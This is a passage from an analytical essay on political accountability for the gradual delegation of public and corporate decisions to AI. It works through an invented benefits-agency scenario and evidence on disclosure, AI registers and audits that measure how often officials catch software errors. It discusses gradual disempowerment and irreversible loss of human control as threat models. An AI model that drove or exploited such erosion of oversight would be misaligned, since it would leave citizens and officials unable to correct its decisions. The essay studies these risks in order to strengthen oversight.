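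*The Chancellor Trap* (2026) offers a related argument that Robodebt's automation made the debts so hard to contest that Cabinet didn't feel the effects of its own policy, whereas complaints would have brought down a manual system much sooner. This seems doubtful for Robodebt, because the government kept the scheme going for years despite heavy public criticism. The argument is more plausible for small losses that few people bother to contest.

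### Would they connect it with government?

Much of the delegation happens inside companies. When a bank or an employer hands its decisions to software, the government may have contributed only by not preventing it, and omissions are harder to trace than acts. People who object will probably blame the company, often with good reason.

Veitch (2025), in *Algorithmic A-Legality*, points out that many of the corporations that governments ought to regulate also supply them with AI systems for security and surveillance. Governments are then reluctant to reveal how the systems work, and trade secret laws help keep the details from the public. A voter might know that an agency uses AI but have no way to learn what officials told the supplier to build.

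Veitch goes much further, arguing that autonomous AI is becoming a form of power that is neither legal nor illegal, so that even strong democracies can't hold it to account. Courts have been better able to assign responsibility than this suggests. Chin and colleagues cite a German ruling on Google's AI search summaries that makes the company operating an AI system liable for damage caused by new statements the system generates. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misled about a discount. But both decisions held a company responsible, which wouldn't help a voter identify the politicians who had left the technology unregulated.

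### Ten years at the benefits agency

A fuller version of the hypothetical benefits agency, with all numbers invented, shows how the problems combine. The software first gives advice, then makes the default decision, and finally decides alone. In the first year, 22 officials handle 100,000 claims and spend 20 minutes on each. By the tenth year, the agency has 11 officials and 200,000 claims.

| Year | Decision | Who makes it | Public record | What a claimant would notice |
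|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Let software recommend whether to pay each claim | Legislature, with both parties in favor | Recorded vote on a large budget bill, none on the clause | Nothing |
| 2 | Buy the software from a private supplier | Agency head under Governor A | Contract notice; the method is a trade secret | Slightly faster decisions |
| 3–7 | Leave posts empty when officials retire | Legislature and two governors | One line in each yearly budget | Longer waits on the phone |
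| 4 | Make the recommendation the default, so that officials must give written reasons to depart from it | Deputy head of the agency | Internal memo | Nothing |
| 6 | Let a bill for yearly audits die | Committee chair | Text of the bill, no vote | Nothing |
| 8 | Set a target of 12 claims an hour for each official | Operations manager under Governor B | Internal performance report | Officials can't explain refusals |
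| 10 | Stop requiring an official's signature | New agency head under Governor C | Published notice, open to comment | No name at the bottom of the letter |

None of these decisions is outrageous. The agency has a backlog and a tight budget, and it seems reasonable to ask officials to explain why they are overruling software that is usually right. Chin and colleagues describe organizations that adopt AI-recommended goals and drift from their real values "without any single decision being clearly wrong". An agency's procedures could drift in the same way.

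Suppose the software wrongly recommends refusing 40 out of every 1,000 valid claims. In the first year, officials catch 32 of these mistakes, so the agency wrongly refuses eight people. If the agency made the recommendation the default and changed nothing else, officials would catch 24 and the agency would wrongly refuse 16. The hourly target alone would have the same effect. With both, officials have five minutes per claim, but writing up the reasons for overruling the software takes longer, so they stop overruling it and the agency wrongly refuses all 40.

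| Rules in force | Mistakes caught | Valid claims refused, per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 32 | 8 |
| Default only | 24 | 16 |
| Hourly target only | 24 | 16 |
| Both | 0 | 40 |

Together, the two rules add 32 wrongful refusals per 1,000 valid claims. Each rule alone would have added eight. The remaining 16 happen only because the rules combine, so they can't be assigned to either official. The deputy head could truthfully say that the default did limited harm until somebody else set the target. The operations manager could say that an hourly target would have been tolerable if staff could still have easily overruled the software.

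In the tenth year, the new agency head sees that nobody has overruled the software for two years, concludes that the signatures serve no purpose and drops them. This is the easiest of the seven decisions to trace, because it has a date, an author and a published notice, and claimants can see the result on their letters. But it adds no wrongful refusals, because officials had already stopped catching mistakes. An opposition candidate could win votes by campaigning against "the governor who let a machine decide your claim", but would mostly be blaming Governor C for harm that earlier officials had caused.

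*Governing Well in the Algorithmic Age* (2026) argues that legitimate authority requires accountable people who are traceable through "unbroken chains of authorisation". That requirement is sensible, but the agency could satisfy it, because each official had the authority to make their decisions and a patient investigator could document them all. The resulting list would include people from three governors' administrations and several legislatures, each responsible for a lawful part of the result, and most of them would not be on a voter's ballot.

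### When the vote comes too late

Suppose in the eleventh year voters elect a governor who promises that officials will decide claims again. Spending 20 minutes on each of 200,000 claims would take about 44 officials, four times as many as the agency has. Many of the people who knew how to assess a claim by hand have retired, and the supplier's staff may understand the agency's working rules better than its own staff do. The governor could probably still keep the promise within a term, but it would cost money that voters might rather spend on something else.

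Klarna, a Swedish payments company, reversed a similar change. According to Chin and colleagues, its AI assistant handled 2.3 million customer conversations in its first month, and the company said the assistant did the work of 700 agents. Service on unusual cases later got worse, and Klarna started hiring people again. It could do so because the decline showed up fairly quickly and plenty of people still knew how to do customer service. If every company, court and agency had made the same change ten years earlier, they would find it much harder to hire people who could do the work.

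*Gradual Disempowerment* and Sahoo's paper are both about losses that nobody could reverse. By the standard in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), people are permanently disempowered only if they lose influence and will never have a realistic way to regain it. The benefits agency doesn't meet that standard. A state might meet it if its politicians could no longer judge the advice they got from AI and the state no longer needed the public's taxes or labor, because voters could then replace the politicians without changing much.

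With most bad policies, punishing politicians late is still useful. It warns other politicians, and the next government can usually stop the harm from growing. But if a loss of human control is irreversible, voters could identify the right person, remove them from office and still not regain their influence. Sahoo argues that the loss would become visible only after it was irreversible. That is possible, but institutions would probably change at different speeds, and a failure in one agency could warn people while others still had time to act.

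### Two decisions from 2026

Some decisions about AI are much easier to trace than those at the benefits agency. On June 2, 2026, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409, described in Reddy's *A Voluntary Licensing Framework for Frontier AI*. The order told national security agencies to build a classified test of AI models' cyber capabilities and to design a voluntary framework for reviewing powerful models before release. Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions*, argues that the result is a licensing system in practice, although the order disclaims any licensing requirement. Later that month, the government restricted foreigners' use of Anthropic's new Claude Fable 5 model in what Brennan Center (2026) calls a chaotic ban.

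The order has a date, a number and the signature of one elected politician. A voter who thinks the government was too strict or too lax about new models knows whom to hold responsible, without working through the votes of hundreds of legislators. AI is also a prominent subject, and journalists, campaigners and rival politicians are looking for mistakes. They can use AI to search years of budgets and memos, which might make old decisions much easier to trace than they were in the savings and loan crisis.

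But the government has kept the framework itself secret. In early August the White House said that it was finished, but would not disclose what was in it, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*). The nonprofit Protect Democracy requested the text, the names of the participating companies and the legal authority behind the framework, and sued on September 1 (Protect Democracy, 2026, *Uncovering the Trump administration’s secret rules for AI model release*). The government then released 132 pages, which revealed the framework only "very partly", according to Marcus (2026, *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*).

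On October 30 the government told Protect Democracy it was withholding all 30 records it had found in response to a narrower request. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 AI Framework Records* (2026) reports that the records include a seven-page document, dated July 31, called "Voluntary AI Framework for Covered Models". The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* adds that the government withheld them despite a September agreement with the nonprofit.

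The government may have good reasons for some of this secrecy. Publishing a test of hacking ability could help attackers, or let developers train their models to pass it. But if an approved model later caused serious harm, voters could trace the review system to the president without learning what standard the reviewers applied or who approved the model. Axios' *Trump's shadow AI policy* describes a wider pattern of case-by-case interventions without clear rules. It is hard to show that an official broke or bent a rule that was never published.

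The order also covers only a small part of gradual disempowerment. It concerns which models companies can release and focuses mainly on the danger of cyberattacks. Even if the White House published every page, a claimant at the benefits agency would not learn why officials had stopped reading claims.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar addressed loss of control more directly in September 2026, when they introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would outlaw superintelligent AI and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. In November, the magazine *Reason* objected that it would criminalize AI that people use today.

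The bill records its sponsors' position, but it reveals little about other legislators' positions unless Congress holds a vote. It will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it by early January 2027, when the current Congress ends. A voter in 2036 could cite it as evidence that Congress had a warning and a proposal. But a legislator who hadn't supported it could reply that it was far too broad, and many voters would find that reasonable. Casar has since called for a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI. Legislators would find it harder to justify a recorded vote against that ban, because the bill would contain less else to object to.

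### Could elections work without the tracing?

Voters don't always need to trace a harm to the decisions that caused it, since they can punish whoever is in power when it appears. That can work if AI causes a visible decline, such as a wave of layoffs, while the party that allowed it is still in office and another party offers an alternative. It works badly for relative disempowerment, because voters who judge a government by results would see faster services and perhaps a growing economy, and might reward the government for them.

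In the earlier model of blame, a party expects no net loss from allowing a harm that appears ten years later, because its rival is equally likely to be in office by then. Quicker benefit payments arrive within the same term. If they are worth 2 points to whoever is in office, and the party has a 95 percent chance of still being there, it expects a net gain of 1.8 points after allowing for the 5 percent chance that its rival benefits instead. A party that thought only about elections would choose the software, even if whoever is governing would eventually lose 6 points over the wrongful refusals.

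If voters turn against both established parties, a new party could take up the issue. The 39 percent of Americans who trust neither party on AI might be open to one. But new parties win seats less easily in the United States than in countries with proportional representation, such as the Netherlands, where Pieter Omtzigt's new party won seats.

Legislators might also act earlier because they fear that voters could later trace a loss of control to their decisions. This is the most promising reply when the loss may be irreversible, since it doesn't require voters to wait for the harm. The survey experiments by Mildenberger and Sahn suggest that political elites pay attention to traceability. Fear is most likely to restrain a legislator who faces a recorded vote on a simple question, expects to stay in politics for many years and has opponents who would use the vote in a campaign.

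But a legislator who fears blame can hide the decision instead of changing it. The committee chair in the benefits agency case had a reason to let the audit bill die, because yearly audits would have produced the evidence critics needed. Fear of blame can also lead politicians to favor the software. A growing backlog would anger claimants within months, while Governor A, who allowed the purchase, may have left politics before any harm from it appears.

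### Could a sudden incident expose the slow change?

An incident can quickly expose problems that went unnoticed for years. In May 2026 Starbucks Korea promoted a tumbler called a "tank" on the anniversary of the 1980 Gwangju massacre, with a slogan many Koreans took as mocking the country's pro-democracy movement. Chin and colleagues recount that the company's investigation traced the slogan to a generative AI tool. Seven people had taken part in a four-stage approval process, and some had signed without opening the attachments. The company's chief executive lost his job. Without the outrage, few people outside the company would have had reason to ask how carefully its staff read what they approved.

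Something similar could happen at the benefits agency. Suppose a faulty update stops payments to 9,000 people in one week. Reporters ask which official approved the refusals and discover that nobody has properly checked one since the eighth year. Claimants who each thought they had been unlucky learn that they share a problem, and an opposition candidate can now connect the refusals to the budget votes and the missing audits. After an event like this, many voters could see that connection at once.

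An incident won't necessarily lead voters to the decisions that reduced human control. The government can fix the faulty update, pay compensation and dismiss a manager without changing who reads the claims. If a hacker or a power failure caused the incident, investigators might never ask who reads them. Good software also makes incidents rarer, so people could go on losing control for longer before anything drew attention to it.

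Responding to an emergency can make things worse. Sahoo's argument implies that each emergency will take staff and money from the long-term work that protects human judgment. Chin and colleagues give the example of a government that replaces an unreliable AI surveillance system on its border with troops, which the neighboring country takes as a threat. The 2026 executive order partly fits Sahoo's account because it concentrates on cyberattacks rather than gradual delegation to AI. But cyberattacks are a serious danger, and one order is weak evidence of a general pattern.

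The timing of an incident also matters. In the agency's second year, an incident would reveal little, because officials were still reading every claim. In the ninth year, it would reveal that officials were signing claims without reading them, while some former claim checkers still worked there and could train others. In the twentieth year, it might cause just as big a scandal, but the new governor would have to ask the supplier how to process a claim.

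## Would disclosure make decisions about AI easier to trace?

Reporters can trace a failure at a benefits agency back to a memo or a budget vote only if the records exist and are accessible. Governments could publish many of these records before anything goes wrong. Some already require organizations to tell people when AI is involved, and some publish lists of the systems their agencies use. How much this would help voters depends on what people do with the information, and the best evidence on that comes from older disclosure policies.

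### What people do with facts about a policy

In February 2008 the political scientists Suzanne Mettler and Matt Guardino asked a representative sample of 526 American adults about three tax breaks. One group gave its opinions, read a two-sentence description of each tax break, and gave its opinions again. Another group did the same but also read about who benefited. For the mortgage interest deduction, it read that most of the money went to households making $100,000 or more.

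Average support for the mortgage deduction, measured from 0 (strongly oppose) to 4 (strongly favor), rose by 0.26 among people who read only the description. It fell by 0.72 among people who learned which groups benefited. Among low-income people who learned this, opposition rose from 6.8 percent to 57.6 percent.

Ashok and Huber (2019), in *Do Means of Program Delivery and Distributional Consequences Affect Policy Support?*, object that no group answered twice without reading anything in between. They also note that much of the change came from people who had first answered "don't know" and may have had doubts all along. The comparison between groups partly answers the first objection, because both groups answered twice and moved in opposite directions. The second objection is harder to dismiss. In Ashok and Huber's own experiments, support for the mortgage deduction stayed high even when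 the description stressed that it favors the rich.

Another item in the 2008 survey raises a different worry, because participants had no way of checking what they read. It named a retirement savings credit that only people with low and moderate incomes can claim, but participants apparently read that the rich gained most from it. The figures presumably described the much larger tax break for pension contributions. Opposition still rose from 5.3 percent to 35.3 percent, which was a sensible response to what participants had read.

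A later online experiment, reported in McCabe's *Costly Regressive and Ineffective*, found smaller shifts. It tested three criticisms of the mortgage deduction, showing each participant no more than one. Support was 82.6 percent when the question was neutral, according to *Knowing the Facts Decreases Public Support for the Mortgage Interest Deduction*, a summary of the results by the housing advocacy group NLIHC. It was 70 percent among people who read about the deduction's cost, 66.7 percent among those who read that it was unfair and 62.6 percent among those who read that it didn't work. Renters were especially responsive. So a single fact can move opinion by 12 to 20 points and still leave a comfortable majority in favor.

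In all of these experiments the researchers showed people the facts directly, whereas a government that mails out information also has to get people to open and read it. In October 1999 the Social Security Administration began mailing workers a yearly four-page statement of what they had paid in and what pension they could expect, about three months before each person's birthday. Gallup was surveying people about Social Security that winter. *Trusting What You Know* (Cook, Jacobs and Kim, 2010) used the survey to compare people born in January and February, who should already have had a statement, with people born from April onward, who mostly had not. Birth month is close to random, so the groups should otherwise have been alike.

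Mailing the statement made people modestly more confident that their pensions would be there when they retired (a standardized effect of 0.10, where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one). The mailing had no statistically significant effect on their answers to 16 factual questions about the program. People who remembered getting a statement did know more, but they also tended to be better educated, better off and closer to retirement, so they may have known more already.

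That is a weak result for a letter about the reader's own money. A line about the use of AI at the bottom of a benefits letter would give people much less reason to pay attention. Disclosure is also easy to cut. In 2011 the agency stopped mailing most of the statements to save money.

Political loyalties can keep people from recognizing a policy's effects even when everyone has heard of it. Mettler (2019), in *Making What Government Does Apparent to Citizens*, recalls that Democrats lost the House months after passing the Affordable Care Act in 2010. Opinion of the act turned mostly favorable only after President Trump took office and Republicans tried to repeal it. The prospect of losing the act's benefits seems to have persuaded people more than its supporters' seven years of explaining them.

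### When politicians supply the facts

Voters often learn about a policy from a politician who wants credit for it. *How Words and Money Cultivate a Personal Vote* (Grimmer, Messing and Westwood, 2012) combined legislators' press releases with experiments and found that people respond more to how many announcements they receive than to how much money the legislator claims to have delivered.

*The Impression of Influence* (Grimmer, Westwood and Messing, 2013) draws on nearly 170,000 press releases that House members issued from 2005 to 2010. Constituents gave legislators credit for projects with only a small chance of happening, and for grants that the legislators had barely influenced. Officials who ran competitive grants, such as those for fire departments, told congressional offices about the awards first. Members could then announce the money in words that implied they had secured it,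 and they later defended the programs against cuts. A voter who read such an announcement learned about an effect and the government action behind it, but was misled about the politician's responsibility for it.

Two versions of a more recent paper differ on how far voters can trust such claims. The January 2025 version of *Credit Claiming and Accountability for Legislative Effectiveness* (Simas, Kistner and colleagues, 2025) used six years of tweets and newsletters from members of Congress and called credit claiming a weak signal. How often members claimed credit explained only 1 to 2 percent of the variation in how effective they were at advancing bills.

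By November, with 14 years of data, Simas and colleagues had changed their conclusion. Effective members did claim credit more often, and nearly 60 percent of people who read invented claims thought the legislator probably or definitely meant them. The earlier and later findings are compatible, because a tendency can be reliable across hundreds of legislators and still reveal little about any one of them. But Simas and colleagues shifted their emphasis from whether claims are believable to whether anyone sees them.

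The November version estimates that legislators' own messages reach only 1 to 5 percent of their constituents. In 2021 and 2022, the average Facebook post by a House member got 892 views, and the average post claiming credit for policy work got 229. A House district has about 760,000 people. Members who claimed more credit did not have higher approval overall.

In the paper's first experiment, 1,000 participants rated a legislator who merely took a position about as highly as one who claimed an achievement. But a second experiment, with 1,380 participants and more specific claims, found some advantage for achievements. If the first result holds for AI, a legislator could gain about as much by declaring that people must stay in control as by writing a law to keep them there.

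All of this concerns good news, but legislators don't tell voters when they have let an agency stop checking its software. Someone else has to find that out and publicize it, so most disclosure about AI would reach voters through journalists, lawyers, auditors and rival candidates, if at all.

### Notices that AI was involved

Notices address visibility, the first condition for tracing. The most ambitious requirements are in the European Union's AI Act, a 2024 law that regulates AI systems according to the risks they pose. Its rules for high-risk systems were due to apply from August 2, 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, postponed them. The amending law took effect on July 27, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026).

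The dates in the table come from Slovenian communications regulator AKOS's *Digital omnibus on artificial intelligence* and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

| Requirement | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Telling people that they are dealing directly with an AI system | August 2, 2026 |
| Marking AI-generated content, for systems already on the market by August 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
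| High-risk rules for stand-alone systems, including those used in employment, education, migration and essential services | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI built into regulated products | August 2, 2028 |

The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, accordingly puts full effect in 2028.

The requirement in the first row covers chatbots, which people can often recognize without being told. A benefits claimant would gain more from the high-risk rules, which require organizations to tell people when a high-risk system makes or helps make a decision about them. Those rules are a year away, and a grace period covers some systems on the market before then.

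The EU's data protection law has given people rights over fully automated decisions since 2018, but a decision can fall outside that category if an official signs it. The EU's top court narrowed that gap in December 2023, when it ruled that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on the score.

Most American notice rules, such as Connecticut's law on hiring, come from states and cities. New York City has gone further since July 2023, requiring employers to publish a yearly bias audit of some automated hiring tools and to notify applicants. Lucas Wright and colleagues checked the websites of 391 employers and found 18 audits and 13 notices. Employers can largely judge for themselves whether their software falls under the law, so the researchers couldn't tell how many were breaking it. The state comptroller later reported that the city had received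 only two complaints about such tools in two years, but applicants who never see a notice don't know they have anything to complain about.

The federal law on mass-layoff notices doesn't require employers to disclose whether AI played a part. New York State's notice form includes a question about automation, but in nearly a year no employer named AI. In November 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Mark Warner introduced a bill to make large companies and federal agencies report AI-related layoffs to the Labor Department every quarter. The bill lapses in early January 2027 unless Congress passes it first. The reports would give journalists figures to track over time, but employers would still decide what counted as AI-related.

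### Public registers of AI systems

A register can link an effect to government by showing that a public body uses a particular system. A 2022 law requires US federal agencies to keep inventories of their AI uses. In December 2023 the Government Accountability Office found incomplete or inaccurate entries from 15 of the 20 agencies that had reported any uses. The inventory published a year later listed more than 1,700 uses, including 227 that agencies thought could affect people's rights or safety. It left out intelligence uses, most military uses and uses by state governments, which decide most claims for unemployment benefits, food stamps and Medicaid.

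Britain has had an Algorithmic Transparency Recording Standard since 2021. In February 2024 the government announced that central departments had to use it, a requirement based on policy rather than statute. That November the *Guardian* reported that no department had registered a system since the announcement. The register was useful to journalists mainly because it showed how few records departments had published. Within weeks of the report, departments published a batch of records.

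In December the newspaper reported that software for spotting suspicious welfare claims had selected people from some groups more often than others. That information came not from the register but from a document that the Public Law Project, a legal charity, had obtained through a freedom of information request.

The Netherlands opened its national algorithm register in December 2022, after the childcare benefits scandal. In October 2024 the country's Court of Audit counted 433 AI systems in central government and found only 5 percent of them in the register. Agencies had no general legal duty to use it.

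The EU is building a database of high-risk AI systems. Companies that sell a system in a high-risk field can decide that theirs isn't high-risk, but they must register that judgment too. The European Commission wanted to drop this requirement, according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines, introduces new rules*, but legislators kept it and reduced the amount of information companies must give. These registrations could become one of the more useful records for tracing, because they document a company's choice to apply weaker rules. A voter would still have to find out who wrote the exemption that allowed the choice.

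There is much less evidence that ordinary citizens use registers than that auditors and reporters do. That needn't be a failure, since citizens can benefit from what auditors and reporters find. Hardly any postmasters read *Computer Weekly*, for example, but its article helped them find one another.

### Votes, names and expiry dates

A register entry usually shows which agency uses a system and why. To hold a politician responsible, voters also need to know who allowed it.

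The US Constitution lets one-fifth of the members present in either chamber of Congress demand a recorded vote. This helps voters trace a decision only if legislators vote on it separately. In the benefits agency case, the software clause was part of a budget bill, so the recorded vote on the bill told voters almost nothing about where each legislator stood on the software.

Governments can also name a responsible official. Under White House instructions from April 2025, each large federal agency has a chief AI officer, who can waive required safeguards for a high-impact system but must justify the waiver in writing. This permissive decision can then be traced to an official and a date. British records include a field for a "senior responsible owner", normally given as a job title. Voters don't elect either official, but a reporter could ask them who approved the policy.

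Expiry dates do more, because they can force politicians to decide something they could otherwise leave alone. Section 702, a US surveillance power that covers foreigners' communications and picks up some Americans' messages, has always had an expiry date. In April 2024, with the power about to lapse, the House voted on an amendment requiring officials to get a warrant before searching for Americans' messages. It failed in a 212 to 212 tie, so every member who voted against it can be said to have cast the deciding vote. But four months earlier, Congress had put off the argument by attaching a short extension to the annual defense bill.

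Politicians can remove a safeguard that has an expiry date by waiting, but they have to act if they want to extend a permission that has one. The federal ban on assault weapons ended in September 2004 because Congress did nothing, and most members never had to vote on renewing it. The 2022 American law on AI inventories puts the expiry date on the wrong thing. It requires the inventories for only five years, but nothing in it makes an agency's permission to use a system expire.

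If the legislature had let the benefits agency use its software for four years at a time, legislators would have had to renew the permission around the fifth year and again around the ninth. By the ninth, half the staff would be gone, and refusing would leave claimants unpaid, so legislators would renew almost regardless of the evidence. The fifth-year vote would matter more, even though legislators would have less evidence to go on.

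Too many expiry dates can also overburden legislators. In the 1970s and early 1980s, about three dozen American states passed "sunset" laws, which abolished agencies on a set date unless legislators renewed them. Many states later repealed or suspended these laws, partly because the reviews took a lot of work and led to few important agencies being closed.

### Using AI to read the records

Most public records go unread because reading them is expensive. Suppose the benefits agency's budgets, contracts, bills and notices total 50,000 pages of 500 words each. A researcher who reads 40 pages an hour would need 1,250 hours, or more than seven months of full-time work. A language model that costs $1 per million tokens (pieces of words) could read them all for about $35, which a small newspaper or an underfunded opposition candidate could afford.

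Newsrooms have started using AI to help track what legislators do. CalMatters, a nonprofit news organization in California, runs a database of legislators' votes, speeches and donations, and uses AI to suggest stories to reporters. CalMatters has reported on legislators who don't vote at all, which has the same effect as voting no and is easy to miss in a roll call.

AI can't read unpublished records, though. Five of the seven decisions at the benefits agency left some public trace. The other two, the default recommendation and the hourly target, together caused the damage, but they appeared only in an internal memo and an internal performance report. Even a perfect search of the public record would give a rather misleading account, in which the budget cuts and the missing audits seemed to explain everything.

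It is also uncomfortable for citizens to rely on AI to learn how AI has taken over decisions, because the company that supplies an agency's software might also supply the assistant that a claimant asks about it. But citizens already depend on journalists and campaigners who have interests of their own. When an AI's answer points to a particular page, a reader can easily open the document and check. An answer that there was nothing to find is much harder to test. If systems from competing companies searched the same records, comparing their results would catch many careless omissions, but could miss those caused by a weakness that all the systems share.

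### Measuring how much people still decide

The most serious objection to registers is that they list systems without measuring how much people still decide. The benefits agency could describe its system completely and accurately in the first year as one in which software recommends and an official decides, and the entry might need no changes by the tenth year, even if officials were deciding much less by then.

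Disclosures could also include the override rate, the share of the software's recommendations that officials overturn. This can show more about who is deciding than a description of officials' formal powers. In Poland, for example, job centers used software from 2014 to sort unemployed people into three categories that determined what help they could get. Clerks could change the category but did so in fewer than one in a hundred cases, according to figures publicized by the Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group. The government scrapped the system after a constitutional court ruling.

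But as at the benefits agency, a low rate can reflect either good software or careless checking. Let e be the share of recommendations that are wrong, c the share of those that officials catch, and f the share of correct recommendations that officials overturn by mistake. Then:

override rate = e × c + (1 − e) × f

In the next table, with invented numbers, f is zero.

| Situation | Wrong recommendations | Share of those caught | Override rate | Wrong decisions per 1,000 |
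|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 10% | 80% | 8% | 20 |
| Year 10, better software | 1% | 80% | 0.8% | 2 |
| Year 10, careless checking | 10% | 8% | 0.8% | 92 |

The two versions of year 10 have the same override rate, but one produces 46 times as many wrong decisions. Publishing the rate as a target would make it even less informative, because officials could reach any figure by overturning sound recommendations.

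The share of errors caught is a better measure, and planting known errors among the recommendations would provide an estimate of it. With 200 planted errors, the estimate would usually be within about six percentage points of the true share, which is precise enough to distinguish a catch rate of 80 percent from one of 8 percent. Airports already test screeners in a similar way, by adding fake images of weapons to X-ray scans.

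Results like these are also easy to report. In 2015 undercover investigators got banned items past American airport screeners in 67 of 70 tests. ABC News published the figure on June 1, and the head of the Department of Homeland Security reassigned the screening agency's acting chief the same day. People who had never read about screening procedures could understand the number and knew which agency was responsible.

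Testing officials with planted errors has weaknesses too. Officials may learn to recognize the errors. An agency that designs its own test can also choose errors that are easy to spot, so an outside auditor would have to run it. The agency would have to stop any planted refusal before a letter went out. The test also would not cover claims that the software settles without showing them to anyone.

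Even a high catch rate would not show that the legislature could still change how the agency works. An auditor could test that once a year by making the agency process a sample of claims without the software, under a rule it had never applied, and publishing how long it took.
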